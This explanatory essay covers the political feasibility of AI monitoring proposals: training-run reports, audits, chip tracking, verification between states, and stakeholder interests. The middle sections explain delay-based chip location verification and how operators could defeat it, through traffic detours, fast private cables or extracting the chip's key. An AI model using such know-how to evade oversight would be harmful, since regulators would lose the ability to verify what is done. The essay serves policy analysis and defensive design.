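# How political feasibility and stakeholder interests affect the adoption of AI monitoring proposals

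## What AI monitoring proposals ask for and what counts as adoption

A monitoring proposal for artificial intelligence (AI) is a plan for someone outside an AI project to regularly receive information about the project's development, hardware, use or failures. The outsider may be a government agency, a private auditor or a foreign state. Companies that train large models, make the chips or rent out computing power hold much of this information, and under a monitoring proposal they would share some of what they now keep private. A stakeholder is any person or organization that gains or loses from such a proposal, or that can help or block it. A proposal's prospects depend on its stakeholders as well as on whether the technology works.

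### The case for government monitoring

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early argument that governments should have a permanent capacity to monitor AI. They wrote that new applications such as face recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard, and that the usual response of convening experts was too slow and ad hoc. Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry.

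Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time so that officials notice changes. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial computer-vision systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and also found large demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark class both as periodic audits and suggest that governments run such tests continuously, partly because developers keep updating their systems after release, so a good result can go out of date. Unlike a one-off study, which needs a single grant, monitoring needs a budget that survives changes of government and, in many designs,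 a company that keeps cooperating.

Whittlestone and Clark argue that governments should monitor AI themselves. They expect in-house teams to produce findings that fit policymakers' decisions, and to leave the public sector with skilled people and reusable tools. They would still let universities and companies do some of the work if governments set the objectives and keep the core datasets. Otherwise, they warn, industry may gain control of the standards and end up assessing its own work.

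The paper closes with three predictions of what would follow if governments did not act:

- Private interests would exploit the gap to deploy AI that harms third parties, and governments would lack the tools to respond.
- Companies would know more and more that governments did not, so that new deployments would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, imprecise laws.
- Someone else would fill the gap, most likely private-sector bodies whose measurements served narrow commercial interests.

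None of the three has a date or a threshold, and they would be hard to score if governments acted only partially. They are more useful as reasons for wanting monitoring than as forecasts, and they leave open whether governments will adopt it.

### The main kinds of proposal

Whittlestone and Clark asked for less than many later sponsors did. They say in a footnote that governments would study what is commercially available and would not seek more than "the information a standard customer could expect to get". They allow for some confidential exchange between industry and government about emerging security threats, but their plan does not require companies to disclose internal records.

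In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes supervising frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, much as banks are already supervised. Laws define these companies by the computing power used in training, by revenue, or by both. A legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings and interview staff. They could also delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

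Access of this kind changes whose agreement a proposal needs. A government can count research papers or test a product on the open market using only its own budget. To read a developer's internal test results, it needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels disclosure, and the developer can fight the law. The table lists six common kinds of proposal, though individual designs vary. The last column shows who bears the work and the exposure, but not how much they cost.

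| Kind of proposal | What outsiders learn | Who reveals it | Who receives it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs and models | Computing power used, capabilities, safety measures, test results | Frontier developers | A government agency, sometimes the public | Developers, in staff time and exposed trade secrets; the agency that has to read the reports |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, who suffered harm, how the company responded | Developers and the organisations that use their systems | A government agency or a shared database | The reporting company, which risks blame and lawsuits; the body that sorts the reports |
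| Outside audits and government testing | How a model behaves under test; whether a company keeps to its rules | Developers, by opening models, records and staff to outsiders | Auditors or government testers, who may pass findings to a regulator or the public | Developers, in fees and delay; taxpayers, where the state does the testing |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing power, and for what purpose | Customers to the provider; the provider to the state | Cloud providers, then a government agency | Providers, in checking and lost custom; customers, in privacy |
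| Chip tracking | Where an AI chip is, or who holds it | Chipmakers, sellers and owners | Usually the agency that enforces export controls | Chipmakers, in engineering and possibly in sales; owners, in privacy |
| Verification between states | Whether another state keeps to an agreed limit | Governments and the firms on their territory | The other state or an international inspectorate | Every participating state, in exposed secrets; firms whose sites inspectors visit |

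Some rows have a low-access version in the 2021 paper. For example, governments could estimate the computing power behind a system from the research that describes it, or keep a national record of harms modeled on the public AI Incident Database. Such estimates are possible only while developers publish the details, which is one reason to ask for compulsory reports instead. Chip tracking has no real low-access version, because customers can't look up where everyone else's chips are. It relies on location verification, a method of checking which country or site a chip is in.

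A single proposal can also combine several rows. Wills's supervision includes reports and testing, and adds the power to intervene. A company that would accept filing a quarterly form may fight hard against an agency able to hold back its next product, so an estimate of the form's chance of adoption will be too high for the whole package. Wills concedes several likely objections, including that supervisors may grow too deferential to better-paid people in industry, that their remit may gradually expand, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that an agency holding company secrets becomes a target for hackers.

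Sponsors choose among these designs without an agreed ranking. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the assumptions behind five US-focused proposals for governing frontier AI, drawn from industry, academia, civil society and the federal and state governments. Most treated skilled people and established processes as important, but the proposals differed on which techniques best reduce the risks.

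### Political feasibility as a dated probability

Majone (1975), in *On the notion of political feasibility*, argued that anyone who calls a proposal politically infeasible should name the specific constraints that block it, as an engineer can when calling something technically infeasible. He objected that political analysts tended to use the word loosely and to confuse it with political cost or political opportunity. He considered three groups of constraints: the political resources available, the distribution of benefits and costs that people will permit, and the institutional framework. Someone who calls mandatory audits infeasible should be able to say whether the sponsor lacks votes, whether the bill puts its costs on a group that the majority will not burden, or whether a second chamber can stop it.

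Philosophers have since tried to pin the concept down. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, treat it as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and a historical context. They distinguish a categorical test (can anyone bring this about at all?) from a comparative one (how does it rank against the alternatives?). Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, puts both into the language of probability. An outcome O passes the categorical test if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0, that is, if the action gives the outcome any chance at all. Almost every monitoring law passes, so the test does little work. The comparative version is a matter of degree:

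SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here SF is "scalar feasibility" and max A is the action, of all those open to any agent, that makes the outcome most likely. Economic, institutional and cultural facts, and other people's reluctance, lower scalar feasibility without reducing it to zero. The agent's own reluctance does not count, because Lawford-Smith does not want people to escape an obligation by declining to try.

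The answer therefore depends on whose options are in question. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, gives the example of American health reform: members of Congress need only vote for a bill, while campaigners must first change the minds of voters and politicians. Silva excludes the likelihood that those members would lose their seats, arguing that a risk to an agent does not limit what the agent can do. That seems right for assigning responsibility, but a forecaster has to include the risk, since a legislator who expects to lose a seat over a vote is less likely to cast it.

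Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, resolves the conflict by letting the meaning of "feasibility" depend on its purpose. For allocating blame, it means the probability of success if the agent tries. For planning or predicting, it means the actual probability of success, which includes the chance that nobody tries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator would have a 40 per cent chance of passing an incident-reporting bill with full effort, but only a 50 per cent chance of making that effort, and that the bill has no other route. The senator's own staff can work with 40 per cent, but an outside observer should put the bill's chance at 20 per cent. Carey's own example concerns campaigners against the death penalty who have good reason to think that voters will respond to the expense of executions and not to appeals to human dignity. The campaigners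 should plan around how voters will respond, even if they deplore it.

The political feasibility of a monitoring proposal is the probability that the people who must agree to it will do so, under stated conditions and within a stated time, or P(consent by date T | conditions C). A usable claim has the form "a 30 per cent chance that both chambers pass this bill by the end of next year, if the governing party keeps its majority". The date matters as much as the probability. Silva points out that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith leave time out of their statement of scalar feasibility, although their argument seems to need it, because obstacles that look immovable this year may be overcome within ten years, particularly if someone works on them.

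Feasibility in this sense is separate from desirability. A bad proposal can have an excellent chance of adoption, and Lawford-Smith argues that a very good outcome may be worth pursuing even when it is unlikely. Feasibility also differs from technical readiness, which is the extent to which a monitoring method has been built, tested at scale and shown to resist cheating. The two affect each other, since officials hesitate to require what engineers cannot yet supply, and Lawford-Smith counts missing technology among the constraints that are absolute today but may disappear later. Even so, a legislature can mandate a method that does not work while a working one has no sponsor.

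### The stages of adoption

A requirement that developers report large training runs, for example, can pass through several stages. It is *proposed* when a think tank publishes the idea, *introduced* when a legislator files a bill containing it, and *enacted* once the legislature has passed the bill and any necessary signature has followed. An agency may then have to set the threshold, form and deadline for reports, which puts the requirement *into rules*. It is *operating* when developers file reports and officials read them. A later government may remove the requirement, which is then *repealed*. A statute can be detailed enough to need no further rules, and a company's voluntary commitment doesn't need to go through the legislature, though the company can also drop it without a vote.

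A monitoring proposal counts as adopted once it has become binding or standing practice and is operating. Many writers use the word for an earlier point. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats adoption as complete when a government formally selects a policy, and puts implementation in a separate phase where results often fall short of what the government adopted. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader cannot tell a signed bill from a working system unless the writer names the stage. If a reporting bill has a 40 per cent chance of enactment and, once enacted, a 60 per cent chance of ever operating, the chance that anyone receives a report is 24 per cent. Two forecasters who agree on these figures could therefore put the bill's chance of adoption at 40 or 24 per cent, depending on which stage they mean.

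A monitoring body can be "operating" without affecting government decisions. Whittlestone and Clark describe this as a natural way for their own plan to fail, with a government paying for a measurement body that never connects with the officials who make policy. They recommend starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need and to named officials who want the answer. A count of laws passed will also overstate how much monitoring exists if it ignores later repeals. Harold Lasswell's early scheme of the policy process, which Signé reviews, allowed for policies ending by including a stage called termination.

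### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account of why some policy ideas get attention while others wait for years is the one political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. Kingdon described three largely independent streams in a political system. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem that government should deal with, often after an accident or a scandal. In the policy stream, specialists develop and compare solutions, and the technically workable ones do best. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group pressure and shifts in public mood. For a limited period, a recognised problem, an available solution and political will may coincide, which Kingdon called a policy window. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time and money in a cause, try to join the streams before the window closes, for example by presenting a solution they have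 long favoured as the answer to a current problem.

Kingdon built the model to explain how issues reach the agenda, so it needs some adjustment before it can explain much about enactment. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, traces later attempts to extend it and reports the common criticism that scholars use its terms but define them differently. In Signé's summary of one extension, Herweg and colleagues divide the policy window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, which determines whether the proposal becomes policy. Vetoes and party numbers matter mainly in the decision window. A later revision by Øvald holds that the agenda window produces only a commitment to act, and that bargaining over content comes afterwards. On that view, a minister's promise of AI incident reporting after a scandal is weak evidence that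 a reporting law will pass.

A disaster alone does not open a policy window. Signé cites work by Birkland which found that the effect of such events depends on the field they strike, including whether the causes are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. Preparation matters because windows can close before a workable solution has enough evidence behind it. The hurried, imprecise laws that Whittlestone and Clark predicted are likely when a surprise opens a window and nobody has a tested text to offer.

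## Checking whether the technology is ready

A sponsor who prepares a bill before a policy window opens has to decide which monitoring methods the bill can require. Engineers often rate a method's maturity by technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from an idea to a system in regular use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) condenses this scale into four grades and applies them to 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware. A method is "currently deployable" if working prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and is "speculative" if it is only a concept.

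A method may need more than one readiness grade if its reliability could depend on customers' cooperation. For example, some software recognises AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, and such classifiers have reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. But Ansari found no systematic test of whether they still work when a customer disguises the training. The method therefore received two grades, "currently deployable" where customers cooperate and "near-term" where they don't.

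### Five questions about a method

It is safer to ask about each aspect of readiness separately:

1. Does a prototype exist? A circuit design or a simulation is not enough, and a test by someone other than the sponsor is worth more than the sponsor's own.
2. Has it run at scale? Nvidia's H100 chip has a secure mode that can prove to an outsider what the chip is running, but according to Ansari the mode does not yet cover work spread over many chips. Frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands.
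3. Does it resist an operator who cheats? The answer depends on who the operator is, because a method that stops a small reseller may fail against a state.
4. What does it cost, and does the estimate include the people who must run it?
5. Can existing equipment be updated? If the method needs new chips, most of the chips in use will lack it for years.

The table applies these questions to five methods. The entries for incident reports are based on what a reporting rule would require of a company. Most of the others draw on Ansari and on Avellar and Grunewald (2026). In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year.

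| Method | Prototype | Scale | Resistance to cheating | Cost | Existing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Not needed | No technical barrier | Weak: a company can leave an incident out | Staff time | Works as it is |
| Cloud billing records | In use | Each provider already keeps them | Weak if customers split work between providers or own their chips | Low | Works as it is |
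| On-site inspection | In use | Limited by the number of inspectors | Good, but inspectors can be fooled | High per visit | Works as it is |
| Delay-based location verification | Yes, on the H100 | Not yet shown worldwide | Disputed | Low per chip | Probably a software update |
| On-chip metering of computation | None found | No | Untested | Unknown | Mostly needs new chips |

A duty to report can be ready years before anyone can verify the reports. Incident reporting, for example, needs very little technology. A regulator can begin with a definition of an incident, a form, a secure database and staff to read the reports. But the company holds the facts, so the regulator may never learn that it failed to report an incident. Reports on training runs have the same weakness. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures for computing power, and that none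 had an independent technical way to check them.

Inspectors can already check some claims in person. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers after the real equipment had left the country. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines run and check the stickers for signs of tampering.

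Another proposed check needs almost no engineering. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips had gone to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS would first need trained staff at the embassies and a registry of who owns which chip.

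Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. However, companies are likely to resist inspections more than a software update.

On-chip metering is much less advanced. A metered chip would count the arithmetic operations it performs, so that an outsider could tell whether a training run exceeded a limit. One proposed design uses a separate processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure, to monitor everything going in and out of the chip. Another spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each needing fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand such circuits would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, so chip area is not the main obstacle.

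Nobody has shown a working meter. Ansari grades metering as "requires R&D" and cites a 2025 review by Barnett and colleagues that also found no functional prototype. The H100 does have counters that track operations, but they were designed for debugging, and the operator can access them through the chip's firmware. They might be enough for monitoring a cooperative company. For a tamper-resistant version, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. A bill requiring metering next year would therefore require technology that companies cannot buy.

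### How delay-based location verification works

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, uses the time a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) compared it with other methods and found it much less precise than satellite positioning but precise enough to help enforce export controls. A check has five steps:

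1. The chipmaker stores a secret cryptographic key on each chip and, usually through a software or firmware update, enables the chip to answer location requests.
2. The chipmaker or another trusted body sets up "landmark" servers at known places near large data-centre hubs.
3. A landmark sends the chip a new random message. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back, which shows which chip replied and that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
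4. The landmark records how long the round trip took.
5. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance and repeats the check from other landmarks to narrow the area.

The conversion is simple. If v is the speed of the signal and t the round-trip time, the distance d between chip and server satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server. If a server in Singapore gets this reply from a chip licensed for use there, the chip is not in China, because the nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is roughly 2,000 km away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit rises to 3,000 km, which includes Hainan and Guangzhou. That doesn't show that the chip is in China, since it may still be in Singapore on a slow connection. Chips are usually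 closer than the limit suggests because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

Even the 1,000 km figure assumes that the signal travels by fibre. Radio signals move through air at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier who wants a limit that holds for any network should use that speed, which raises the limit to 1,500 km. The higher limit doesn't change the result in the Singapore example.

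### What the check can miss

An operator can cheat in several ways. Avellar and Grunewald describe operators sending traffic on a detour to lengthen the delay, which makes the result inconclusive. An operator with a fast private cable can also shorten the delay, though not below the physical limit. This could fool a verifier who assumed ordinary internet speeds to get a smaller circle. Someone who took control of a landmark server could report false times.

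The most serious weakness is that someone with physical access could extract the chip's key, which would let another device near the landmark answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue, and say it is unclear whether current chips could withstand a physical attack. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

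Some limits remain even if nobody cheats. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't reply, so the method won't detect diversion during shipping until the chip fails to come online where it should. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off, disconnected or smuggled, so the rules need to set a limit on how long an owner may leave it unresponsive before someone investigates.

A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any hardware, and ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented capacity supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. Even perfect chip tracking wouldn't affect that use unless cloud providers also checked their customers.

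A method with these gaps can still help catch smugglers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an early sign of suspicious activity would let BIS aim its few investigations better, even if some smugglers got through. A treaty between rival states would need a more secure method, because a state is far more able than a smuggler to extract keys or take over servers.

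### What it would cost

The published cost estimates differ. Brass and Aarne estimate that setup and several years of maintenance would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne, give under $1 million for the firmware alone and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published both papers, so the second estimate isn't an independent check on the first. A large chipmaker could easily afford either amount, but a budget office would want to know why they differ.

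In a cost-benefit analysis summarised on CSET's *Export Controls* page, CSET researchers found ping-based verification more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended adding a small number of inspections. The number of chips helps explain this result. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about the CSET work, quotes one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Inspectors can't visit every site that might hold some of them, but they can use software to query every connected chip and then visit the sites where the replies look wrong.

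### The dispute over whether chip tracking works

The argument over readiness has centred on the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed it and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae, a news site that relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

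But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says in the same account that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia has not confirmed this and did not respond to questions about it.

Foster's account is weaker evidence because it is unclear what Nvidia had agreed it could do. According to Infobae, the bill would let a company meet the requirement through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, so a company could truthfully say that it can comply and still believe that signals are unreliable. Foster also has a reason to present the bill as easy to carry out. However, he is a physicist who has designed chips, and when he told Reuters in 2025 that the tracking technology was readily available, the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

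Nvidia's own products provide better evidence than the private conversation. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described optional software for customers that estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for two older generations. In December 2025 it presented Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could report which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

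Fleet Intelligence provides good evidence on two of the five questions, because it shows that working software exists and that at least some chips can run it without new hardware. It provides little evidence about cheating, because the customer decides whether to install it and a smuggler wouldn't. It also sends information to the owner, while a monitoring proposal needs that information to reach someone outside. To serve as monitoring, the tool would have to be compulsory, send its results to BIS or an auditor, and withstand attempts to fool it.

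Much of the public argument arises because one side is talking about prototypes and the other about global scale, so they can both be right. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on the H100 and to Nvidia's statement that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations reply that the method needs to be validated at global scale before the law takes effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this condition circular, because companies can't test a system worldwide without deploying it. That is true of a worldwide test, but a smaller trial would avoid the problem. Brass and Aarne suggested that chip designers start with the chips at highest risk. BIS could attach such a trial to a few export licences, hire a team to try to cheat, and publish how often the team succeeded and how often the system wrongly flagged honest owners.

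Both sides have commercial interests. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* presents the principles as simple, but GeoComply sells location-checking technology and might gain customers from a mandate. Nvidia's admission that the software is feasible deserves more weight than either the association's letter or the vendor's report, because it goes against Nvidia's own interest.

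Several of Nvidia's other objections do not concern readiness, so a successful trial would not answer them. In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported the company's warning that secret backdoors create dangerous vulnerabilities, although the bill did not require a way to switch chips off. When MIT Technology Review asked about tracking in October 2026, Nvidia replied that authorities and the media had found only insignificant diversion of controlled products. Even if correct, that claim concerns whether tracking is needed, not whether it works.

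### What published ratings assume about politics

Ratings by researchers with no commercial interest can also mislead, because some of them include political assumptions. Scher and Thiergart rate ping-based tracking "High" for feasibility and expect it to take two to four years to design and introduce. All their ratings assume strong political will to curb the risks of frontier AI, comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. Their "High" rating means that engineers know of no major technical hurdle, and doesn't measure how likely a legislature is to agree.

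Their "Low" rating is harder to use because it covers any mechanism that is either especially difficult politically or very hard technically. A forecaster who reads "Low" as a technical grade and then lowers the estimate again for bad politics will count the same obstacle twice if politics was the reason for the rating. Ansari avoids this for remote disabling, which means shutting down chips from a distance, by grading it "requires R&D" on technical grounds and "speculative" on political ones, since many states would refuse to let another government switch off their computers.

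*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many international agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, while others would need large investments. The pessimistic assumptions strengthen the finding, but it doesn't show that governments would want such agreements.

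Time estimates also vary with their assumptions. Avellar and Grunewald treat delay-based verification as possible within about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald are concerned with export enforcement, where slowing smugglers down is worthwhile, whereas Scher and Thiergart consider states that try to break a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald also rate the method's effectiveness "High", which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced, state-linked buyers. That rating seems generous given the ways to evade the method that they list, and they acknowledge that their ratings reflect judgement, not empirical tests. Anyone who cites a rating should also state the opponent and political conditions it assumes.

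### Measuring what a model can do

Audits of AI models face a different technical limit, because an auditor with full access may still lack a good enough test. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR said that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a law required extra safeguards for models with horizons above 40 hours, an auditor using those tasks couldn't tell whether a model needed them. The auditor could report that the model's horizon was probably at least 16 hours, which would support a rule with a lower threshold.

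Scher and Thiergart divide the problem of testing another party's model into three parts: confirming that it is the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and making the test informative. Secure modes on chips may help with the first two by showing that the model under test is the one in use without revealing how it works. They don't make the test more informative, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluations as at an early stage. Even with better access, therefore, an auditor would not have grounds to certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

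Auditors can already check much of what a company does. They can compare its records with its published safety policy, confirm that it ran the tests it promised, interview staff and see whether managers acted on the results. But in a framework cited by Ansari, Brundage and colleagues say the highest level of audit is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. That level combines short-notice inspections, hardware checks and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception.

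Legislators often avoid the testing problem by using training compute, the total computation used to train a model, as a stand-in for its abilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Compute is easier to report than a capability, but a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Ansari notes that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, a rate that would multiply it by 16 in two years. Developers can also make a model more capable without crossing the threshold, for instance by training a smaller model on a larger one's output or by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer. A law can let an agency revise the threshold as tests improve, but the agency then needs staff who can judge when a new test is good enough.

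## Working out who gains, who pays and who can block

If a bill would make AI developers pay for outside tests of their models, the developers are likely to follow it more closely than the people it would protect. The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group gets a law passed, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. One member of a small group with large stakes may still gain enough to act alone, but in a large group each member's share of the benefit is usually too small to justify the effort.

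Suppose a successful campaign would be worth V to a whole group, and one member would receive a fraction F of that value. The member has reason to pay the campaign's cost C alone only if

F × V > C

A hypothetical audit law would cost each of five developers $20 million a year and be worth $5 a year to each of 100 million households. The households would gain $500 million a year in total, five times the developers' combined cost. But if a developer could defeat the bill with a $10 million campaign, it would save twice that amount in the first year, while no household would do much for $5. The bill may therefore fail even though its benefits exceed its costs.

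Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they manage this by offering members something extra, as a union offers services to people who pay dues. A few wealthy donors can also fund a campaign on the public's behalf, as they did for AI safety in the 2026 elections.

### Which proposals face organised opposition

The political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this reasoning into a grid that classifies policies by whether people expect the benefits to go to a few or to many, and whether they expect the burdens to fall on a few or on many.

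| | A few pay | Many pay a little each |
|---|---|---|
| **A few benefit** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Client politics: the few who benefit usually win quietly |
| **Many benefit a little each** | Entrepreneurial politics: organised opponents face an unorganised public | Majoritarian politics: the result depends on broad opinion |

Most monitoring proposals belong in the entrepreneurial cell. The placements below are judgements, and changing a proposal's design can move it to another cell.

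| Kind of proposal | Who benefits | Who pays | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on training runs and models | The public | A few developers | Entrepreneurial |
| Incident reports | The public | A few developers, or every organisation that uses AI if the rule is broad | Entrepreneurial, or closer to majoritarian if broad |
| Outside audits | The public, and audit firms that win the work | A few developers | Entrepreneurial, partly interest-group |
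| Government testing | The public | Mostly taxpayers | Majoritarian |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The public | A few providers and their customers | Entrepreneurial |
| Chip tracking | The public, and sellers of location technology | A few chipmakers and the owners of chips | Entrepreneurial, partly interest-group |
| Verification between states | The public in every participating state | Taxpayers, and firms whose sites inspectors visit | Majoritarian, with some organised opponents |

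An entrepreneurial proposal needs one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs to make the public care about it, because its opponents are already organised. A sponsor can weaken the opposition by moving some of the cost to taxpayers, for instance by having a government institute do the testing, but the budget then becomes the point of dispute.

None of these proposals starts out as client politics, but licensing could become so if only established developers could realistically obtain a licence to train large models. Those few companies would gain protection from competitors, while millions of customers would each pay slightly more.

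### What developers want

Large frontier developers have reasons both to support and to oppose monitoring. A single national rule is cheaper to follow than differing state rules, though a company that wants uniform rules may also want weak ones. Developers also care about their reputations, and AI policy experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* mentioned regulatory certainty, profit and a sincere concern for public safety as other motives. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would spare them new spending while their competitors had to catch up.

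Audit costs can put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A threshold that exempts small companies removes most of the large companies' advantage. One interviewee, an economist, doubted that regulation adds much of a barrier when a training run already costs a billion dollars.

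Developers also want to protect trade secrets, however. An outsider who reads internal test results may learn how a company trains its models, so a developer will usually prefer a confidential report to a public one.

A company can support outside audits and oppose liability for harm without contradicting itself, because the price of an audit is predictable, while liability has no fixed limit and a court may set the amount years after the harm. If an audit costs $5 million a year and a company has a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit, the expected cost of the lawsuit is $100 million a year, twenty times that of the audit. Liability also grows with the number of customers, so the market leader can face the largest burden, whereas an audit's fixed cost is hardest for small competitors to bear.

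Audits can increase a developer's liability, because anyone who later sues can use a report that warned of the danger as evidence. A developer may therefore support audits only if the reports stay confidential or a good report gives it some protection in court.

Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters so that anyone can run them. They can report on training as easily as other developers, but they often can't see who uses a model after release and can't recall it. This makes duties to monitor use or report incidents much harder for them to meet. Two experts in Wei and colleagues' study independently mentioned the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act.

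### What the other stakeholders want

Chipmakers lose little if developers have to report training runs, but chip tracking may deter their foreign customers, which helps explain Nvidia's opposition to chip bills. A cloud provider would probably object less to checking its customers if its competitors had to do the same. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so their position on a bill may depend on which part of the business it affects.

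Investors in start-ups have reason to oppose even a rule that currently applies only to the largest companies, because they hope some of their start-ups will become large. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, each gave $12.5 million to a campaign network that favours light regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). By the election, each had given it $25 million.

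Safety groups care intensely about monitoring but depend on donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety. Opponents can cite such a gift as evidence that the safety movement serves one company's interests.

Other stakeholders may support a proposal without giving it priority. Unions have more reason to care about jobs and worker monitoring than about where chips are located, so a bill that covers workplace incidents should interest them more than one limited to catastrophic risks. Security officials would value information about foreign AI projects and smuggled hardware but may want to keep it secret, which would conflict with safety groups' demands for publication. A regulatory agency gains staff and authority from a monitoring law but takes the blame if it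 misses a warning, and it may resist a duty that comes without a budget.

A committee chair can stop a bill at the committee stage by not scheduling it, without having to argue against it. A stage at which a single person or body can stop a proposal is called a veto point. Supporters have to get a proposal past every veto point, so opponents need to win at only one.

### Capture or a shared interest

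The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed mainly for their own benefit. Shaping rules or their enforcement to serve the industry instead of the public is called regulatory capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's argument to technology and predicts that companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would rather have courts apply general laws on fraud, contracts and harm than have legislatures pass laws for each new technology.

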